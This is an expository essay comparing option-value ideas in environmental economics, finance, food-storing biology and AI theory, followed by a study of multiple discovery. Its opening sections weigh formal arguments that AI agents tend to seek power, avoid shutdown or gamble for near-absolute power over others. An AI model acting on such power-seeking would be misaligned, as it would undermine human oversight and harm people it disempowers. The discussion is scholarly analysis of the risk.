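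Thorstad objects that rearranging an agent's values is a poor way to predict how it will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it is not just luck that these values aren't the other way round. If blackmailing and murdering her are added as options, a crime has the highest value in three quarters of the possible rearrangements, but Thorstad is no more likely to commit one. He expects a superintelligent system to learn values in a similarly reliable way, even if its training is imperfect.

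The count also depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. If room L in the example became nine such rooms, the left side would have nine of the eleven rooms, and 82% of rankings would favour it. If the theorem describes real agents, designers could keep them harmless by offering them Dreamland. But real agents might see the nine rooms as much the same, in which case counting rooms is a poor guide to their behaviour. The same doubt applies to the thousands of states in which Pac-Man is alive, many of which differ only in details an agent might not care about.

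Tarsney replies that arguments about AI risk depend on a default tendency towards power-seeking, and on training being hard enough that developers cannot be sure they have removed it, rather than on goals being random. He leaves open how hard the tendency will be to remove. Turner's theorem identifies situations in which it could arise, but only evidence about training can show how likely a particular system is to have it.

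### Desires drawn at random

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, but gets a different result. He assigns a random value to each complete way the world could turn out. The values are independent, have the same average, and are equally likely to be a given amount above or below it. An agent with such desires, making a single choice between two acts, is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, because any set of desires that favours the first act has an equally likely mirror image that favours the second. This holds even when the choice is between calculating more digits of π and stopping to take resources from humanity.

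With three or more acts, the agent is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. The expected utility of an uncertain act is an average over several outcomes, so it tends to fall in the middle, while a certain act is more often the best or the worst. Suppose one act has a certain outcome and two others each depend on a coin toss, and all five possible outcomes are different. If their values follow a normal distribution, the certain act is the best about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%. Gallow doubts that this bias favours Bostrom's list, because an agent that improves its own reasoning cannot foresee what it will later choose, and keeping a disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than destroying it.

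One reply is that resources are useful for later choices, and a single choice has no later choices to follow it. A one-off model of the fork treats "right" as an act with a fixed set of consequences and leaves out the later choice between A and B. For decisions in several stages, Gallow does find a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, as well as a bias towards keeping one's present desires.

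Gallow denies that having more choices later is the same as having more power or resources. Thorstad reports his point that disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. Gallow also notes that more options take longer to consider and can cause resentment among those who have fewer. He therefore disagrees with Turner and colleagues mainly about whether seizing resources would give an agent more options, a question their theorems do not settle.

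### When goals are needed to compare options

Tarsney's framework is more general because the agent can have any utility function over final outcomes and need not collect rewards at each step. Some of his results compare a set of lotteries with a larger set that contains it. These results don't assume that all rearrangements of a goal are equally likely, so Thorstad's objection to counting rearrangements doesn't affect them. They require only that no range of utility functions has zero probability or, if the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. But in real choices, one set rarely contains the other.

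To compare other sets, Tarsney swaps the names of outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do, and assumes that the rearranged utility functions are equally likely. If one set contains a renamed copy of another, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the first set as the second, and strictly more likely if the first set also extends beyond the copy in every direction.

An extra option may make no difference to whether an agent goes up or down. Suppose going up leads to outcome 1 with probability 1/2, outcome 2 with probability 1/3 and outcome 3 with probability 1/6. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries. The first is the same lottery with the probabilities of outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, and the second gives outcome 2 a probability of 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. Agents that prefer outcome 2 to outcome 1 would go down even without the second lottery, and those that prefer outcome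 1 still go up when it is available.

Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness true but uninteresting. An ability gained without giving anything up is never a disadvantage, but the same is true of owning birthday candles. Tarsney responds that his results also concern what agents will risk. If an agent values its present position at 0.5 and a more powerful one at 0.6, it will try for the more powerful one as long as the chance of ending up with 0 is below 1/6. When the larger set of options extends further in every direction, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will accept some such risk, though it may be tiny.

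Tarsney also proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. The proof compares two positions in a case with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. The table gives the expected utility of each position for two kinds of agent.

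| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent chooses the first position, where it can avoid the only outcome it dislikes, while the hard-to-please agent chooses the second, where it can make the only outcome it likes more probable. That one outcome can be completely random in both cases, so we can't tell which position gives an agent more power just by assuming we know nothing about what it likes. The answer also depends on whether agents of its kind tend to be easy or hard to please.

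An agent might also dislike power-seeking itself. Tarsney admits that no prediction about such an agent could be certain. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it, and the two possibilities may cancel out. But if developers train a system to avoid seeking power, it is more likely to dislike power than to like it, unless the training fails.

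### Near-absolute power

The difficulty in comparing positions disappears when one of them gives absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent in that position can have its favourite outcome whatever its goals, so it would not prefer any other position. No real agent could have absolute power, but a position very close to it would be worth almost as much.

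How much an agent would risk for such a position still depends on its alternatives. Suppose each of the two agents in the table can either favour one outcome or gamble on gaining absolute power, where success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0. The hard-to-please agent should gamble if the chance of success is above 1/2, and the easy-to-please agent only if it is above 5/6. An easy-to-please agent that could already rule out one outcome would have nothing to gain from the gamble.

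Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more about AI systems that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about those in a world of many competing powers. In such a world, seeking power is risky and can mean giving up other things, such as a quiet life. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason for concern for anyone worried about catastrophe.

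One agent's power need not come at the expense of others. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person could be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others could not prevent it.

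## Whether the fields found one result or several

Environmental economists and financial economists both calculated what a decision-maker gains by waiting for more information before taking an irreversible step. Specialists disagreed for more than a decade about whether the two calculations measure the same quantity.

### Quasi-option value and the value of waiting

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that quasi-option value in environmental economics is equivalent to option value in finance. Fisher had introduced quasi-option value with Arrow, and he hoped the equivalence would give environmental economists a "license" to borrow from the much larger finance literature. The paper appeared in a journal in 2000.

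The financial quantity, from Dixit and Pindyck's book, is the value of being able to invest either now or after learning more, minus the value of having to invest now or never. In the valley example, developing now is worth 20, never developing is worth 16, and waiting for the news before deciding is worth 21. The Dixit-Pindyck value is therefore 21 − 20 = 1, while quasi-option value is 5.

The same numbers show where Fisher's proof goes wrong. He wrote the Dixit-Pindyck value in a form that, for the valley, becomes

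max{20, 6 + 15} − max{20, 6 + 10}.

Here 6 is the wild valley's benefit now, and 15 and 10 are the expected benefits next period with and without learning. Fisher cancelled the terms that appear in both maxima, which leaves 15 − 10 = 5, the quasi-option value. But such terms cancel only if the same alternative is larger in both. In the valley, waiting is better in the first maximum and developing now is better in the second, so the difference is 21 − 20 = 1.

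Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out the flaw and split the Dixit-Pindyck value into quasi-option value and the gain or loss from postponing when no news will arrive. A planner who postpones without learning expects 16 from the valley, 4 less than from developing now. Subtracting this loss from the quasi-option value of 5 gives a Dixit-Pindyck value of 1. Fisher conceded that year that the two values are equal only in special cases, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015).

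Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, had read Fisher more charitably. They thought he might have been assuming that preservation is the better first step with or without learning, in which case the cancellation is correct.

Traeger worked out a relation that covers every case. Let NPV be the value of developing now minus the value of never developing, and let SOV be the simple option value, the gain from being able to develop next period without any news. Traeger's relation is then equivalent to

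Dixit-Pindyck value = max{QOV + SOV − max{NPV, 0}, 0}.

For the original valley this gives 5 + 0 − 4 = 1. The table adds three variations.

| Valley | Develop now | Never develop | Wait, no news | Wait for news | QOV | Dixit-Pindyck value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 5 | 1 |
| Development yields 12 now | 22 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Wild valley yields 11 now | 20 | 21 | 21 | 26 | 5 | 5 |
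| Wild valley yields 13 now, development yields 12 next period | 22 | 23 | 25 | 29 | 4 | 6 |

In the second row, developing now is so profitable that the planner would not use an option to wait, so the option is worth nothing. In the third row, preserving is better even without news, as Aslaksen and Synnestvedt's reading of Fisher requires, and the two values are equal. In the last row, the Dixit-Pindyck value is larger because it also counts the 2 that the planner gains, even without news, from being able to develop next period.

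The 2015 paper concludes from cases like the last row that Hanemann was wrong to treat the value of information as a lower bound on quasi-option value. But the bound holds if the planner without news can also postpone. In the last row, the value of information is then 29 − 25 = 4, the same as quasi-option value. It is 6 only when the comparison is with a planner who must decide now or never.

Quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck value measure different things. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) describes quasi-option value as the value of learning if the land is preserved, and the Dixit-Pindyck value as the net value of preserving if the planner will learn. The 2015 paper describes both in terms of option trading. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the value of an American option minus the gain from exercising it immediately. Quasi-option value is the lesser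 of the values of a put and a call, because new information helps only by correcting the plan the planner would otherwise follow.

In Pindyck's widget example, a firm that waited a year without news of the price would still build. With news, it can cancel if the price falls and avoid spending $800 on income worth $550. This right to cancel is a put option worth ½ × 250/1.1 = $114, which is the quasi-option value. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the $86 that the firm gains by waiting for the news instead of building now.

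Both quantities lead to the same decision when used correctly, but quasi-option value is easier to misuse. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and will turn out to be worth either 4 or nothing, with even odds, so investing now is worth 1 on average. If waiting a period reduces every amount by a tenth, quasi-option value is 0.45, and a planner who compared only this with 1 would invest. But postponing is worth 0.9 even if the planner learns nothing in the meantime, so waiting is worth 1.35 in total and is the better choice. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 1.35 minus 1, or 0.35, and a positive value means that waiting is better.

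The two literatures describe the same decision, and both values depend on the difference between choosing before and after new information arrives. An environmental economist can therefore use the financial models, as Fisher argued, but cannot put a Dixit-Pindyck value into a formula that requires quasi-option value.

### Conditions in the four fields

Finance and environmental economics are closer to each other than either is to biology or AI theory. The table compares the main models in each field.

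| | Environmental economics | Finance | Food storing | AI theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is uncertain | Benefits of wild land | Prices and project values | Winter food, survival, theft | The agent's goal |
| Who is uncertain | The planner | The firm | Nobody needs to be | An outside observer |
| What cannot be undone | Development | Spending on the project | Eating the food, or starving | Shutdown and other final states |
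| Whether others react | Not in the basic model | Only in models with rivals | Yes, by stealing | Not in the main theorems |
| Conclusion | Learning never makes preserving worse, but preserving is better only under conditions | Waiting is better until the project reaches a threshold value | Storing is better under conditions, and up to a limit | More options are never worse if free, and under symmetry conditions at least as many goals favour them |

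The economic fields and AI theory agree most closely on irreversibility. A person who can swap A for B without charge gains nothing by waiting to choose between them. Turner and colleagues prove something similar about power. If an agent can move between two states in one step each way, the power of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. They also suggest that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase immediately, because that would reduce its options, much as developing the valley reduces the planner's.

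The fields differ most in how they treat other parties. Theft is central to the biological models, where it can determine whether storing food is worthwhile. Financial economists have added rivals to their models, but the 2015 paper reports only one known attempt to do the same for quasi-option value, which ran into theoretical difficulties. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a formal account of when agents that seek power disempower others. Their theorems therefore leave out the kind of interaction that made Schelling's house buyer better off with fewer options.

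The conclusions also differ in kind. Some results show that having something is never worse than not having it, as long as having it requires no sacrifice. Others show that more is better only up to a limit, because there is a loss to set against the gain. The investment threshold in finance and the best size of a bird's store are both of this second kind, but so is the best amount of fertiliser to spread on a field. A best stopping point is too common to show that two theories share anything more specific.

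### Uncertainty about the world and about goals

In the economic models, one decision-maker does not yet know the state of the world but will learn it before making the final choice, whereas each agent in the AI theorems already knows what it wants. Tarsney also assumes that his agents are certain their utilities will never change. He draws their goals at random to represent the ignorance of an outside observer trying to predict what they will do.

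The formulas still look alike. Quasi-option value includes E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}], the best available benefit averaged over states of the world. Turner and colleagues' measure of power includes the best achievable total reward averaged over reward functions. Both average a maximum, but the planner can use that average to decide what to do, while an agent that knows its goal has no use for an average over goals it does not have.

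Suppose keeping a door open lowers a person's payoff by 1, and the room behind it has a one in ten chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. A person who will learn the room's value later should keep the door open, since the expected gain is 10 − 1 = 9. Now suppose there are ten robots. The room is worth 100 to one of them and nothing to the others, and each robot knows whether it is the one that benefits. The average gain from keeping the door open is still 9, but nine of the ten robots will let it close. An economist can use the average to advise the person, but predicting what a randomly chosen robot will do requires counting the robots that gain from keeping the door open.

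Turner and colleagues use a similar distinction to explain why the action that leads to more power is sometimes optimal for only a minority of goals. Their measure of power depends on a mean, whereas the share of goals for which an action is optimal behaves more like a median. Large gains under a few goals can raise the mean without changing what most agents do.

The counting theorem applies even when the observer knows the reward function. Suppose an observer knows that the robot at the fork would get 9 in room L, 5 in room A and 1 in room B. Going right is better under four of the six ways of assigning these rewards to the rooms, but this robot will go left. The count can help to predict behaviour only if the observer does not know the real assignment.

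An AI agent, like the planner, can also be uncertain about the world. If a robot wants gold and knows only that the gold is in room A or room B, it gains by keeping access to both rooms until it learns which. The learning inequality applies directly to this case, without any need to count goals.

### Kreps's preference for flexibility

Kreps connected these two kinds of uncertainty in 1979. He considered a person who ranks menus now and will pick one item from the chosen menu later. The ranking has to be complete and consistent, and it has to satisfy two further conditions:

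- A menu is at least as good as any part of it.
- If adding some items to a menu does not improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first does not improve that one either.

Kreps proved that anyone whose ranking of menus from a finite set of items meets these conditions chooses as if they had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu M at

V(M) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s).

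The sum is over the possible tastes s, p(s) is the probability of taste s, and the maximum is the value u(x, s) of the best menu item x for someone with that taste. The sum has the same form as the left side of the learning inequality, with tastes in place of states of the world.

Gul and Pesendorfer's diner, who would rather not have a hamburger on the menu, violates the first condition. A person violates the second if they think that neither tea nor juice alone would improve a menu of coffee, but that adding both would. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that anyone who meets the first condition can be described as extremely pessimistic about their future tastes, whether or not they meet the second. The person in the tea and juice example acts as if they will want whichever of the two is missing. So preferring larger menus alone doesn't show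 that someone is averaging over possible tastes.

Even when both conditions hold, the ranking does not reveal what the person believes. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that standard models of this kind cannot separate tastes from beliefs. Suppose a menu with only A and a menu with only B are each worth 5, and a menu with both is worth 10. The person may think they are equally likely to want A or B, and value the one they want at 10. Or they may think they will want A with probability 1/4 and value it at 20, or B with probability 3/4 and value it at about 6.67. Both give the same menu values. Sadowski solves this by letting the person's ranking of menus depend on events that others can observe.

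A person can also be unsure about both their future tastes and the state of the world. Nehring (1999) modelled someone choosing between plans when the state of the world determines which menu each plan leads to, and they may not know what they will want from that menu. For example, a traveller might book a hotel without knowing which restaurants will be open or what they will feel like eating. Under Nehring's conditions, the person averages over both kinds of uncertainty in the same way.

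An observer who averages over an agent's possible goals therefore values the agent's positions by the same formula that Kreps's person uses for menus, though the agent itself need not. Suppose a robot at the fork has to pick a corridor before it receives its goal, and the reward for each room is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. It will always go right, because the better of two unknown rewards is higher on average than a single one. A robot that already has its goal goes left whenever L has the highest reward, which is a third of the time.

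Kreps's theorem describes why the first robot values the extra room. The second robot judges a menu by its best item, so it values an extra room only if it likes that room better than all the others. Uncertainty about goals can therefore give an agent a reason to keep options open, just as uncertainty about the world can, but the agent itself must be uncertain, not just an observer.

### What remains without the learning inequality

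One way to measure how much the fields share is to ask what each would lose without the learning inequality. Environmental economics would lose its main result, because quasi-option value is the gap between the two sides of the inequality. Finance would lose its general reason for waiting to learn about prices, but it would keep its method of pricing an option by copying the option's payoffs, which needs no average over anyone's forecasts. The formula for the investment threshold also requires more than the inequality, because the threshold depends on how the project's value moves and on what the firm gives up by waiting.

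In AI theory, the learning inequality explains why average power rises with the number of rooms a robot can reach, but the counting theorem holds without it. Tarsney's version requires only the menu inequality and a symmetry argument based on swapping the names of outcomes. The economic models have no counterpart to that symmetry argument.

The biological results would hardly change if learning were left out. Whether hoarding benefits a bird depends on how much more likely it is than other birds to recover what it stored, and on how much fitness it loses by storing food. A store lets a bird choose when to eat, and the learning inequality applies to that choice if the bird finds out how cold each day is before deciding. But in the models of theft, hoarding would be beneficial even if every bird had to eat its store on a fixed date.

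The two economic fields therefore share a model as well as an inequality. AI theory uses the same elementary mathematics to answer a different question, and the biological models share mostly the theme of giving something up now for a later benefit. Someone who knew the learning inequality could derive quasi-option value in a few lines, but would still need the idea of copying an option's payoff with other assets to price the option, the idea of swapping goals to prove the counting theorem, and a model of theft to explain why a willow tit hides seeds.

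## Whether the discoveries were independent, and what that says about difficulty

A result that several groups found independently is probably easier to find than one that only one group found. But a group that read another's work, or learned from the same teachers, adds less evidence of this than a group that worked independently. The claim that option value is easy to find therefore depends on how many of its discoveries were independent.

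### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented data on marriage and descent in about 350 societies. Certain customs tended to occur in more complex societies, and Tylor concluded that societies pass through the same stages. Francis Galton objected that some societies might have borrowed their customs from neighbours or inherited them from common ancestors. *Parasites and politics* recounts that Galton compared such customs to duplicate copies of one original. Anyone who counts each copy as a new case will overestimate the evidence, a mistake anthropologists now call Galton's problem.

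Several species of tit, for example, hoard food, but if hoarding evolved only once in that family, as Vinken's evidence suggests, they inherited the habit from one ancestor and count as a single case. Hoarding squirrels are a second case, because birds and rodents almost certainly evolved the habit separately.

An idea found in several fields is more likely to be easy to discover if the fields found it independently. Suppose each field has a 90% chance of finding an easy idea and a 30% chance of finding a hard one. If four fields find an idea separately, the evidence favours "easy" by a factor of 0.9⁴/0.3⁴ = 81. If two find it separately and the other two copy it, the factor is 9. If one finds it and the other three copy it, the factor is 0.9/0.3 = 3.

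Some discoveries were clearly independent. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) describes the case of the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for sums of powers. Takakazu Seki's account came out in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli's in Switzerland in 1713, both posthumously. Two scholars who examined possible contacts between Japanese and European mathematicians concluded that the discoveries were independent.

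Most cases are less clear, because researchers often share methods even when they do not share results. If two people reach the same result with the same borrowed method, that is good evidence that the result is easy for anyone who has the method, but weaker evidence that it is easy for someone who would have to invent the method first.

### Who drew on whom

Arrow and Fisher's paper on wild land and Henry's paper both appeared in 1974, ten years into the debate Weisbrod had started. Henry used the term "option values" in the title of another paper that year. Even if neither Henry nor Arrow and Fisher had seen the other's work first, they had both come to the question through that debate.

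Environmental economics and finance stayed separate for longer. Traeger writes that their two option values developed independently until 1994, when Dixit and Pindyck's book brought real options to a wide audience. The later dispute over whether the two values were equal supports this, since economists would hardly have taken until 2005 to settle it if one value had come from the other. But both groups were economists trained in the same methods, and Arrow had written about irreversible investment by firms in 1968, six years before his paper with Fisher.

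Within finance, the main discoveries were connected. Black and Scholes credited Merton with suggesting part of their argument, so the 1973 papers were not independent. Myers then built on the theory of share options, as did McDonald and Siegel. Samuelson and McKean had already obtained McDonald and Siegel's formula. Samuelson became interested in Bachelier's work in the 1950s after hearing about it from Leonard Savage, the statistician who proved the learning inequality in 1954.

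Biologists took game theory and dynamic programming, which solves a problem by working backwards from later decisions, from mathematicians and economists. The mathematician Colin Clark worked in both biology and economics. He published a paper on irreversible investment in fishing fleets in 1979 and later helped Brodin and Lundborg to model dominant and subordinate birds. But the theory of hoarding was not copied from the economic theory. Andersson and Krebs published their condition for hoarding to persist despite theft in 1978, and the basic economic models have no counterpart to it.

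Natural selection led some birds to store food, independently of economics and without any theory of why it helps. The habit is evidence that storing food is worthwhile in some environments, but not that someone reasoning about those environments would easily work out why.

AI theory has the clearest line of descent. Omohundro took the theorem about consistent preferences from economics, Bostrom built on Omohundro, and Turner and colleagues open their paper with the hypothesis that both had put forward. They also mention a thought experiment by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, in which a machine turns the whole planet into computing equipment to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers. The three papers belong to one tradition, so they count as one case.

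Turner and colleagues acknowledge that economists had studied something similar, called turnpike theory, and cite a 1976 paper by Lionel McKenzie. Turnpike theory is about how an economy should grow if its planners want a certain mix of goods at a distant date. For many different final mixes, the best plan spends most of the time close to the same path of fast growth, much as drivers bound for different towns use the same motorway for most of the way. Economists therefore knew by the 1970s that different final goals can require the same accumulation of resources. Turner and colleagues do not derive their theorems from this work.

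Several of these lines of work trace back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Schelling knew the book from reviews, and biologists later adapted the theory of games it started. It also contained a theorem of the kind that Omohundro took from economics.

The idea that people want power as an all-purpose means is much older. In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as their present means of obtaining some future good, such as riches, reputation and friends. He argued that people keep seeking more power, even if they would be content with a moderate amount, because they cannot be sure of keeping what they have without acquiring more.

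Hobbes used no mathematics, and his argument depends on rivals, whom the main AI theorems leave out. But his book has been famous for more than three centuries, so a modern author who argues that almost everyone has a reason to seek power may have absorbed the idea from Hobbes, or from someone who had read him, without remembering the source.

A fair count is closer to two separate discoveries than four. Environmental and financial economists reached closely related results, apparently without borrowing from each other. AI theorists started from economics, and the biologists' results differ too much from the others to count as the same discovery. In the calculation above, two separate discoveries favour "easy" by a factor of 9 instead of 81, and the real factor is lower still because the economists had shared training.

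### How often discoveries recur

In "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called such cases multiples. The usual explanation is that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, and enough people work on a problem, someone is almost bound to solve it. Merton noted that scholars had repeatedly rediscovered this explanation too, and that Francis Bacon had set out its main parts some 350 years earlier.

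Multiples can also arise by chance when discovery is far from certain. Suppose that many people search separately for a large number of results, and that they find each result m times on average. If discoveries are independent and all the results are equally easy, the probability that exactly k people find a given result follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

When m is 1, the probability that nobody finds a result is e^(−1), or 37%. The probability that exactly one person finds it is also 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. The table gives the figures for other values of m.

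| Average discoveries per result | Nobody finds it | One person finds it | Two or more find it | Multiples among known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

If possible results have an average of one independent discoverer each, more than a third of them are still unknown. A historian who studies only the known results will find that 42% were discovered more than once, and may wrongly conclude that discovery is close to inevitable.

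Simonton's *Select Publication Abstracts* summarises two tests of this explanation. In 1978 he found that a Poisson distribution predicted almost all the variation in Merton's collection of multiples and in Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded that many possible discoveries must fail completely, and that scientific progress is largely a matter of luck. A year later he compared chance, individual genius and the spirit of the times as explanations for 579 multiples. Chance explained them best, followed by the spirit of the times.

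The share of results that nobody finds, however, is an extrapolation. Nobody can count undiscovered results, and a list of multiples also omits results with only one discoverer. The estimate comes from fitting a curve to the cases with two or more discoverers and extending it down to zero.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found that the Poisson curve does not fit. They selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations that later authors often cited without also citing the papers' own sources. They grouped papers as versions of one discovery if they had the same most-cited source. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for example, each recast a result of Kurt Gödel's in the 1930s. Large groups were much more common than the Poisson distribution predicts. They found the same pattern in Merton's 264 cases, in Simonton's list of 1,434, and in 880 cases from a database of protein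 structures.

Li and colleagues nevertheless agree with Merton that discoveries are inevitable under the right conditions. The long tail of results found by many people does not establish this, because it would also appear if some results were much easier to find than others. Suppose people find half of all results 1.8 times on average and the other half 0.2 times, so the overall average is still 1. Then 1.8% of results are found by five or more people, compared with 0.4% if all were equally easy to find. But the share that nobody finds also rises, from 37% to 49%.

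Li and colleagues' method also runs into Galton's problem, because it identifies multiple discoveries by looking for papers with a common source. They state in the caption to their main chart that such discoveries are not independent. Another of their examples is the double helix, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson had seen one of Franklin and Gosling's X-ray photographs before he and Crick built their model.

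Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how often discoveries coincide across a whole field. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each structure in a shared database, which keeps it secret until the paper is published. If two teams deposit the same structure during this period, neither has copied the other's entry. About 5% of projects between 1999 and 2017 (3,279 of 67,297) coincided with another team's in this way. The chance that another team would publish first between a paper's submission and its publication was 3%. The 822 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed put this chance at 27%, greatly overestimating it.

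Clancy reviewed several such studies in *How common is independent discovery?*. He estimated from a 1966 survey of scientists that a rival overtakes about 2.5% of projects. Disputes over who was first to invent something affected only about 0.02% of US patents. Clancy then asked what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If someone else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing the result each year, the probability that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54% to 67%.

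This estimate depends heavily on the period the 2% or 3% covers. Clancy assumed a project that takes a year, but Hill and Stein's 3% covers only the few months that usually pass between submission and publication. If that time is four months, there are 60 such periods in 20 years, and the probability that nobody else publishes the result is 0.97⁶⁰, or 16%. So similar percentages can make rediscovery look either unlikely or very likely. The chance may also change as a field develops, and it varies between ideas. Clancy thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that researchers already expect to be important, and much less common for the rest.

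Researchers usually stop looking for a result once they can read it, so it is hard to observe how long a second discovery would take. The Cold War provides a partial test. Clancy describes research showing that American and Soviet mathematicians had limited contact during it and concentrated on different subjects. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on problems of that kind. Ideas found by one group of able mathematicians could remain unknown to another for decades.

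### Which cases people notice

Merton pointed out that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. He wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that are "still poorly identified". The same gap exists for option value, because nobody has listed the fields that dealt with irreversible choices but never worked out the value of postponing them.

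People also discuss option value as a repeated discovery because it recurred, and this selection can mislead. Suppose four fields could each find any of 1,010 ideas, of which 10 are easy and 1,000 are hard. Each field again has a 90% chance of finding an easy idea and a 30% chance of finding a hard one. All four fields will find about 6.6 of the easy ideas (10 × 0.9⁴) and 8.1 of the hard ones (1,000 × 0.3⁴). A list of the ideas found by all four will therefore have about 15 entries, and more than half will be hard ideas that happened to recur.

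Repetition is still evidence that an idea is easy, because it raises the odds from one easy idea for every 100 hard ones to about four for every five. But a person who starts with the 15 repeated ideas and forgets the other 995 will think the evidence is much stronger than it is. The 15 ideas are also a poor guide to whether a field would find some other idea, since they were selected for having recurred.

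*Re-inventing Willis* gives a list of this kind for mathematical models. It includes seven discoveries or rediscoveries of the branching process between 1845 and 1944. The branching process is a model of how a population grows or dies out when its members reproduce at random. Galton, who had warned about duplicate copies, was one of the rediscoverers, along with Henry Watson in the 1870s. The list makes it more believable that environmental and financial economists could overlook each other's work for 20 years. It can't show how often models recur, because it leaves out those discovered only once.

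### Short proofs, easy questions and obvious uses

A result may need a long proof, answer a question that is hard to think of, or have a use that is hard to notice. It can be hard in one of these ways and easy in the others, and the historical delays help show which difficulty held researchers up.

| Earlier step | Later step | Delay | What was probably missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes's argument about power, 1651 | Theorems by Turner and colleagues, 2019 | 368 years | Mathematics, then the question |
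| Jordan's work on permutation groups, 1870 | O'Nan and Scott's theorem, 1979 | 109 years | A use |
| Bachelier's option formula, 1900 | Black, Scholes and Merton's method, 1973 | 73 years | Readers, and the idea of copying |
| Van der Waerden's conjecture, 1926 | Its first proof, 1979 | 53 years | A proof |
| Savage's proof of the learning inequality, 1954 | Quasi-option value, 1974 | 20 years | The question |
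| Quasi-option value, 1974 | Dixit and Pindyck's book on real options, 1994 | 20 years | Contact between the fields |

Van der Waerden's conjecture concerns the smallest possible value of a quantity calculated from a grid of numbers. It is the only case in the table where people had a clear question but couldn't find the proof. Georgy Egorychev and Dmitry Falikman then proved it separately at almost the same time. Lipton (2011), in *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?*, wondered why this happens to problems that have been open for decades.

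Lipton's colleague Ken Regan suggested a Poisson model in which a proof is equally likely to arrive at any time. In the examples they considered, the average time from question to answer was about 27 years, so a second proof should arrive within a year of the first in roughly 4% of cases. Lipton thought such pairs were more common than that among major results in the fields he knew best. The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested in the comments that this happens because new tools make a problem easier, so several people may become able to solve it at about the same time.

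In 1984, editors received four announcements of the same new polynomial for telling knots apart, all within a few days. The four groups had worked independently, but all had drawn on recent work by the mathematician Vaughan Jones. Another of Lipton's readers remarked that mathematicians could easily have discovered this polynomial in the 1960s. If so, it had been within reach for about 20 years, and people found it quickly only after Jones's work drew their attention to it. The result therefore looks much easier judged by the four discoveries in 1984 than by the 20 years before them.

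In 1979, Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about permutation groups, which describe ways of rearranging a set of objects. Whitty reports that most of the theorem was already in a book that Camille Jordan had published in 1870. Nobody had taken up Jordan's result, probably because it was not much use until mathematicians had nearly finished classifying the basic building blocks of finite groups. Once they could combine it with that classification, they quickly began using it.

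The delay between Bachelier and Black and Scholes was partly because few economists knew of Bachelier's work before the 1950s. But Bachelier also had not shown how to copy an option with shares and borrowed money. That idea was hard to think of, even though it needs only school arithmetic when the share has just two possible future prices. John Cox, Stephen Ross and Mark Rubinstein published this simple version only in 1979, six years after Black, Scholes and Merton had solved the harder problem of continuous trading.

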